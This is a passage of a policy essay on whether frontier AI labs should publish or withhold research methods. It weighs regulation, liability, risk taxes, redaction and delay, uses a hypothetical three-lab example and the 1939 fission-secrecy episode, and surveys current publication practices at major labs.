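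The subscribers do not object to a company that decides alone to slow down. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also accept that companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation. The Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr* (1961), even when the companies want a law that would reduce competition. Amodei acknowledged the antitrust problem in his essay and suggested that the government mediate the discussions or at least enable them. Weil had suggested in 2024 that antitrust exemptions might be warranted to restrain a race. But an exemption for agreements to withhold methods would need limits, because companies could describe almost any commercially valuable secret as dangerous.

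### Regulating open release directly

Weil suggests that "some form of direct regulation of open source may be warranted" but does not say what form. A legislature could require a licence to post the weights of models above a certain level of capability, make developers delay a release while others prepare defences, or require an assessment of what the release would add to models already available.

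California's legislature passed such a rule in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The bill, SB 1047, was a stricter predecessor of SB 53. It would have barred developers from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model, or someone's modified version of it, would cause or materially enable a critical harm such as mass casualties. That would have included the risk of a terrorist adapting the weights, but not the OpenAI half of Weil's example, in which a different company's model does the damage.

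The main objection to licensing is that it would reduce the benefits of open release for competition and outside research. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency that advises the US president, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

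A rule about weights would also not cover much of the acceleration that worries Weil. Lab B may learn more from a methods paper than from weights, and a rule that also covered papers would burden universities and invite a constitutional challenge. Nor would an American rule stop Chinese developers from releasing their own weights. The case for direct regulation is therefore stronger for direct misuse than for the three-lab example. With direct misuse, a delay can give hospitals and software companies time to fix weaknesses.

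### Making the leading companies share the cost

Under a proposal called shared residual liability, Lab C would pay as much as it could for an accident it caused, and the other frontier companies would jointly owe the rest. American nuclear operators already have a limited arrangement of this kind. If an accident costs more than the responsible operator's insurance covers, the other operators must contribute up to a fixed amount per reactor.

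Suppose Lab C causes the $10 billion accident but has only $1 billion. If the five other frontier companies, including Lab A, share the remaining $9 billion equally, Lab A owes $1.8 billion. Victims would not need to show that Lab A's paper contributed to the accident.

Lab A would owe the same amount if it had never published anything, because its liability comes from membership in the group. It would still have a reason to think before publishing, because a publication that raises the risk of the accident by 0.12 percentage points adds about $2.2 million to its expected payment. That is only 18 percent of the $12 million of expected harm, but much more than negligence law would probably make it pay. If Lab A were a university group outside the scheme, it would owe nothing.

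The scheme would also give the other companies a reason to make sure Lab C finishes its tests. But it makes careful companies pay for a careless one they may have no authority over, and a large enough accident could bankrupt several of them. It might also strengthen the leaders, since a newcomer such as Lab B would become liable for their accidents as soon as it qualified as a frontier company. If the members tried to control one another's release dates, they would face the antitrust problem again.

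Weil prefers to require each company to buy liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous capabilities. A developer that can't persuade an insurer or its own investors to cover the risk would not be allowed to deploy its system. An insurer would have reason to check Lab C's tests, but it would charge Lab A nothing for accelerating its rivals if courts would never hold Lab A liable for that. There may also not be enough insurance available. The Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint cites Anthropic's statement to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident.

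### A tax on risk

In principle, a tax could charge Lab A for exactly the risk it adds. Lab A would pay $12 million when it published, so it would publish only if it thought the method was worth more than that. Nobody would have to wait for an accident or find out why Lab C hurried.

Weil objects to such a tax on the grounds that one lab's contribution to the risk is too hard to measure. The running example supports him, since plausible guesses of the expected harm range from $800,000 to $114 million. If officials charged $12 million for a publication whose expected harm was really $800,000, they could prevent it even if it would have done far more good than harm. If the expected harm was really $114 million, the tax would be much too low.

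Other policies share this difficulty with taxes. Weil points out that every programme for reducing AI risk, including his own plan for punitive damages, depends at least implicitly on an estimate of the risk. But he argues that a jury has an advantage because it makes its estimate after a system has failed, when the failure has revealed something about the danger. That advantage is smaller for a publication, because an accident at Lab C may show what was wrong with Lab C's system without showing how much Lab A's paper contributed to the accident.

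A tax that singled out publications could also be unconstitutional in the United States. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, partly because a government that can tax the press separately can threaten it. A tax on the computing power used for training would be easier to defend and to measure, but Lab A would owe the same amount whether it published its method or kept it secret.

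## Deciding what to publish, when and in how much detail

Few laws stop Lab A from posting an ordinary methods paper, so the decision is usually its own. A reasonable procedure is to name the finding and who could use it, estimate how much it would speed up rivals and what benefits it would bring, compare ways of releasing it, have outsiders check the reasoning, and write the reasons down. Labs can make mistakes at every step, and they most easily make the ones that favour what they already wanted to do.

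### The finding and its readers

A single publication can contain an idea, training settings, code and a trained model, each useful to different people. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, say that the readers who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", where they can use the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it themselves. An original idea mainly helps strong groups that narrowly missed it. Code helps weaker groups, since strong ones can write their own from the paper, and the trained model helps those who can't afford the training. Lab A should therefore list each part of its publication and who would gain from it. In the three-lab example, Lab B is in the Goldilocks zone for the method, while Lab C may already have something as good.

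This list of readers will be incomplete if it includes only welcome ones, such as university groups, or only the most capable. A hostile government may be able to build a text generator without help from published research, but Shevlane and Dafoe point out that many other wrongdoers have less talent and computing power.

Lab A can estimate how much a paper would speed up Lab B by reconstructing Lab B's project and counting the steps the paper would make unnecessary, but it seldom knows much about Lab B's plans. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, suggests a question that Lab A can answer from its own plans. If another group released this work and Lab A didn't already have it, would Lab A find its own task easier or feel pressure to hurry? If Lab A would hurry, its managers can't easily claim that other labs wouldn't. The answer is less informative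 if Lab A is much more cautious than its rivals. Researchers who have worked with an idea for a year may also underestimate how much it would help others because they forget that it isn't obvious.

### Attackers and defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a publication gives more help to people who want to misuse a technology or to people trying to prevent misuse. They leave out general benefits such as economic growth and scientific progress, so a paper that helps the first group more may still be worth publishing.

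"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) considers whether attackers and defenders would get the knowledge anyway, and whether they could understand and apply it. For defenders, it also considers how many more people would look for a solution after publication, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it would be to get everyone to adopt it.

Publishing details of a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers. The software's maker can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves. Security researchers therefore tend to warn the maker, wait a while and then publish.

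OpenAI applied this reasoning to AI in 2019, when it released its language model GPT-2 in stages over nine months, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version to show that holding it back was futile. One of them objected that delays in disclosing software flaws often last only about a month.

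Shevlane and Dafoe think this comparison is misleading because AI can exploit ordinary human habits, which are much harder to change than software. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone. People recognise one another by voice, and a software update can't change that. Software that detects fakes has limits too. Researchers built Grover, a model that writes fake news, to learn how to detect such text, and found that the articles their detector missed were harder to catch unless it could train on many new examples. Some knowledge barely helps defenders. For example, the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium doesn't help someone build a bomb shelter.

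"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" tentatively concludes that publishing AI research will do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. This conclusion is based on comparing fields, not on measuring what happened after particular publications. It also fits voice imitation better than a model that finds software flaws, because companies can patch those flaws, though hospitals with old equipment may be slow to do so.

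The three-lab example has no attacker, and the closest thing to a defender is a hospital or regulator that might notice the fault in Lab C's system. A paper on a training method gives them little help. Lab A could make its paper more useful to them by including the safety tests it runs on its own systems.

### Comparing forms of release

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies, universities and campaign groups, lists many alternatives to publishing everything at once. A lab can wait until safeguards are ready, release weaker versions first, announce a date in advance, or hold its work until another group is about to publish something similar. It can also share the work only with selected researchers, leave out some parts, or let people use a model through a website without giving them the weights.

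Suppose the method in the three-lab example is worth $9 million to other companies and their customers, and publishing it in full adds the usual $12 million of expected harm. Full publication then does $3 million more harm than good. Lab A could instead publish the idea and the results without the settings and code. If this redacted version keeps three quarters of the benefit ($6.75 million) and a third of the harm ($4 million), it does $2.75 million more good than harm.

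Now suppose there is a 50 percent chance that someone else would publish the same method at once. Lab A might be tempted to halve the harm and leave the benefit alone, which makes even full release look worthwhile:

| Form of release | No discount | Only the harm halved | Harm and benefit halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | −$3 million | +$3 million | −$1.5 million |
| Redacted | +$2.75 million | +$4.75 million | +$1.4 million |
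| Withheld | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Halving the harm but not the benefits is correct if the other publication would speed up Lab B just as much without bringing those benefits. Otherwise, full release is still a mistake.

Shevlane and Dafoe would not discount either figure for the chance that another researcher publishes first. They advise researchers to ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Without the discount, the figures don't accurately forecast what one paper will do, because they include harm that would have happened anyway. But leaving it out may be a good rule for a competitive field in which every lab has a motive to exaggerate how soon others would publish. Lab A doesn't have to decide whether to apply the discount here, since the redacted version is best in every column.

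The result depends most on the estimate of harm. With these proportions, redaction is best if the full paper's expected harm is between about $3.4 million and $20 million. Lab A should publish everything if the harm is smaller and nothing if it is larger. The example's earlier guesses ranged from $800,000 to $114 million, so they are compatible with all three decisions. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about whether Lab C would cut its tests and how much danger that would add. Lab A would therefore learn more by spending a week investigating Lab C than by estimating the commercial value of its own method more precisely.

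The other important input is how much harm remains after redaction. If rivals can work out the missing settings and 60 percent of the harm remains, the redacted paper does $7.2 million of harm and $6.75 million of good. Partnership on AI describes a student who reconstructs a system from the parts its developer thought were safe to publish. Lab A can check for this by asking a few engineers who didn't work on the method to reproduce it from the redacted draft.

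A delay can work better than redaction if the danger is limited to a known period. Suppose Lab C will release its system in three months. If Lab A waits four months to publish, the paper can't affect the tests on that system. If the $9 million of benefits would have arrived evenly over three years, losing four months of them costs $1 million. But Lab C will eventually test another system, and the paper may put pressure on the lab then. A competitor might also use the four months to launch something similar without safeguards.

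### Review and records

Someone other than the authors should check these estimates. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) makes six recommendations, two for each of three groups:

- Researchers should report what a paper contributes, why they did the work, what its consequences might be and how much computing power it took. They should also make discussion of consequences a normal part of research.
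- Research managers should review possible consequences early in a project, and praise people who point out risks.
- Conferences and journals should have peer reviewers check whether authors have thought seriously about consequences. They should also set up a separate process for deciding whether a paper is too risky to publish.

Early review is probably the most useful of these for Lab A, because a team that has finished a paper will be reluctant to give it up. The advice to report computing power could backfire, because Lab B could use the figure to estimate how much copying the result would cost. Partnership on AI recommends reporting it partly because it shows what a malicious group would need to train a similar model.

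Wasil and colleagues reviewed how biologists, computer security experts and nuclear authorities handle dangerous information, and made proposals for AI labs. Before an important release, researchers would answer a questionnaire about acceleration, careless competitors and alternatives to full disclosure. A review board with at least one person each from the technical safety, governance and security teams would then advise the lab's leaders. The board would examine perhaps three to ten decisions a year in depth.

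These board members would work for the lab, however, and Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that the members might fear retaliation for opposing a paper their managers want to publish. Outsiders are more independent, but each one adds some risk of a leak. If each person who knows a secret has a 99.5 percent chance of keeping it, the chance of a leak is about 2.5 percent with five people and 39 percent with 100. (Wasil and colleagues give 60 percent for 100 people, which is roughly the chance that nobody leaks.) Five outside reviewers are therefore a small risk compared with letting the whole company read the draft.

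The third proposal is "responsive release", in which a lab writes up its finding, has the document time-stamped and stores it privately with its reasons for withholding it. If another team publishes much the same finding, the lab publishes its own paper. If nobody does within a set period, the lab may publish anyway. Robert Hooke did something similar in the seventeenth century when he published his law of springs as an anagram so that he could later prove he had discovered it. Responsive release reduces the pressure to publish first, though Wasil and colleagues expect the two teams to share the credit. One drawback is that other labs may spend months rediscovering a method that the first lab has already written up.

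Lab A's written record should contain its estimates, the alternatives it considered and a checkable prediction, such as that Lab B will need at least eight months to use the method. Partnership on AI suggests that a lab imagine regretting publication a year later and ask what went wrong, then do the same for a decision not to publish. A patient's lawyer might use such a record against Lab A, but it could also help Lab A show that it took reasonable care.

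### When several labs have the same result

Even if every lab means well and follows a careful procedure, they can collectively publish too much. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why with a simple model. Suppose five labs have found the same method, and publishing it would do $3 million of net harm. Each lab makes an independent estimate, with errors that are as likely to be too high as too low and have a standard deviation of $3 million, and publishes if its estimate is above zero. A single lab then has about a 16 percent chance of publishing by mistake. But one publication is enough to release the method, so the chance that it comes out is:

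1 − (1 − 0.16)⁵ ≈ 58 percent

When several labs could each publish the same finding, the lab with the most favourable estimate of the consequences decides for everyone. Something similar happens at auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

Labs could reduce the problem by sharing their evidence, or by each requiring a bigger margin before publishing. In a version of the model where the true values vary as much as the errors, four labs should each require an estimate at least one standard deviation above zero, which is $3 million in this example. Labs could also vote, and requiring a majority of the five labs for publication would reduce the chance of a mistake from 58 to about 3 percent. But a real vote might break antitrust law, and labs would have to reveal that they had the method. Bostrom and colleagues therefore suggest that someone who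 can't hold a vote should imagine how it would go and respect the likely result.

In the model, the labs' errors are independent. In practice, labs read the same papers and hire from the same universities, so they may all make the same mistake. If they do, having many labs adds less danger, but a vote among them also corrects fewer errors.

Bostrom and colleagues also consider the objection that much progress has come from people who defied the majority. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, would probably have lost a vote among officials on whether to leak the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going. They reply that people may remember successful defiance more easily than failures, and that the curse may have done some good when other pressures made people too timid. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes a more favourable view of acting alone. AI labs already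 have a commercial reason to keep valuable methods secret, which works against the curse, but this doesn't help if even one of the five benefits commercially from openness.

### Nuclear fission in 1939

Physicists faced this problem in early 1939, just after learning that uranium atoms can split. Several groups were trying to find out whether splitting released neutrons, which could split more atoms and start a chain reaction. In February Leo Szilard wrote from New York to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, suggesting that they keep such results secret. Szilard, Enrico Fermi and their colleagues sent papers to an American journal but asked it to hold them, and leading physicists in Britain were willing to cooperate. Joliot's group, which had already reported in March that fission released neutrons, declined to join the plan in early April, and Szilard and his colleagues let their papers appear. On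 22 April the French group published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission, which was too high but suggested that a chain reaction was possible.

Joliot's reply to Szilard was a version of the replaceability defence. He said the proposal came too late because the American press had already reported similar work, as the historian Spencer Weart recounts in *Scientists with a Secret* (1976). One refusal ended everyone else's restraint, as the unilateralist's curse predicts. But the French were also competing to be first, whereas Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone cares only about the common good.

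Germany reacted within days. On 24 April two chemists in Hamburg, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, told the military that nuclear physics might lead to an explosive far more powerful than any existing one. Physicists in Göttingen had also alerted the education ministry, which held a meeting about uranium on 29 April. The French papers probably sped this up, but perhaps not by much, since chemists in Berlin had discovered fission and German physicists could measure neutrons themselves. Germany never built a bomb, so the publication did not lead to the disaster Szilard feared, but Joliot couldn't have known that in April 1939, so the outcome doesn't prove that he was right to publish.

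A later attempt at secrecy worked better. In 1940 Szilard persuaded Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. The German physicist Walther Bothe also measured graphite but got a discouraging result, probably because his sample was impure. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce. Publishing Fermi's figure might have exposed Bothe's mistake, although historians disagree about how much difference that would have made.

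In the same year the physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee to review papers on uranium for American journals. The journals recorded when they received a sensitive paper and printed it after the war, so its authors kept their claim to the discovery. Wasil and colleagues now propose something similar, but it would be harder to arrange among competing companies in several countries than it was among a few dozen physicists during a war. The secrecy also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission and wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb.

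Another physicist, Joseph Rotblat, realised in 1939 that a chain reaction was possible and at first decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he told colleagues because he feared Germany was working on a bomb. He could change his mind because, as Wasil and colleagues point out, a decision to withhold can be reversed, unlike a decision to publish.

### What AI labs do now

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The new rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) describes the embargoed papers as "strategic" papers on generative AI. One researcher could not imagine the company now releasing its papers on the transformer,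 the architecture behind today's language models, which Google published in 2017. According to joshuaberkowitz.us' *Shifting Tides*, DeepMind replied that the rules let researchers know early on what they can publish, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year.

DeepMind's reported motive for the embargo was commercial, but the delay may still reduce acceleration. The best open-weight models trail the leaders by roughly four to seven months, so a six-month embargo covers much of the period when a method is most useful to a follower. Researchers told the newspaper that DeepMind had also held back work showing weaknesses in Google's own models and in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Safety is a less plausible reason for withholding that work.

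In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the architecture, training data, computing power and training method, citing both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Before releasing the weights of its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, it retrained the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, then compared the result with its own closed models and other developers' open ones. That is a good way to estimate how much a release adds to the risk of direct misuse, but it doesn't show how rivals will respond.

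Anthropic decides what to publish based on the subject of the research. It said in 2023 that it rarely published work on capabilities because it didn't want to speed up AI progress, and in 2025 it released free tools for tracing how a language model arrives at an answer. But safety research can also advance capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, began as safety research and was later used to train ChatGPT.

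Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) commits the company not to release a model that would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic attack, unless it can reduce the risk. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". DeepSeek has been more open. In September 2025 it published a peer-reviewed version of its R1 paper in *Nature*, with more detail on training and safety than the original. But DeepSeek had already released the weights in January, so the reviewers could improve the paper but not influence the decision to release the model.

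Many smaller companies publish almost nothing. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (Xu, 2026) reports that John Ioannidis of Stanford and his colleagues studied 317 private AI companies that had each been worth more than $1 billion, and found that more than half had never led a scientific paper or preprint. The study did not count blog posts and technical reports, which many AI companies prefer. Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, said this is because AI companies often gain little from disclosure, whereas patents protect drug companies that publish their discoveries.

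When a lab withholds research to keep Lab B from catching up, outsiders can't easily tell whether its motive is safety or profit, because both are reasons not to publish. Partnership on AI warns that a company may present protecting its intellectual property as social responsibility. Outsiders can better judge the motive by whether the lab publishes information that would embarrass it without helping a competitor build anything, such as the results of failed safety tests. A lab that withholds a method for safety reasons should also be willing to show it to independent safety researchers who promise confidentiality.

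In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said that outside reviewers should be free to publish their main findings. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that both companies nevertheless sought strict control over publication until at least 5 October, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that reviewers working inside them would reveal trade secrets. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reviews and approves reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it removes confidential details without asking to approve whole reports, and lets reviewers say when it has made large cuts. OpenAI's arrangement resembles the redacted paper in the example, with the advantage that readers know something is missing.

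Secrecy does the most harm when only the developer knows about a danger. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (Nolan, 2025) reports an August 2025 complaint about the company's late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which people were already using before they could read about its risks. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports a fear in November 2026 that some of these models were too unsafe to release. The public can learn about such dangers only from the companies, their staff or the evaluators they let in. A lab can withhold its training method and still publish what it has learned about how such models fail, which would help other labs' safety researchers without giving competitors the means to catch up.
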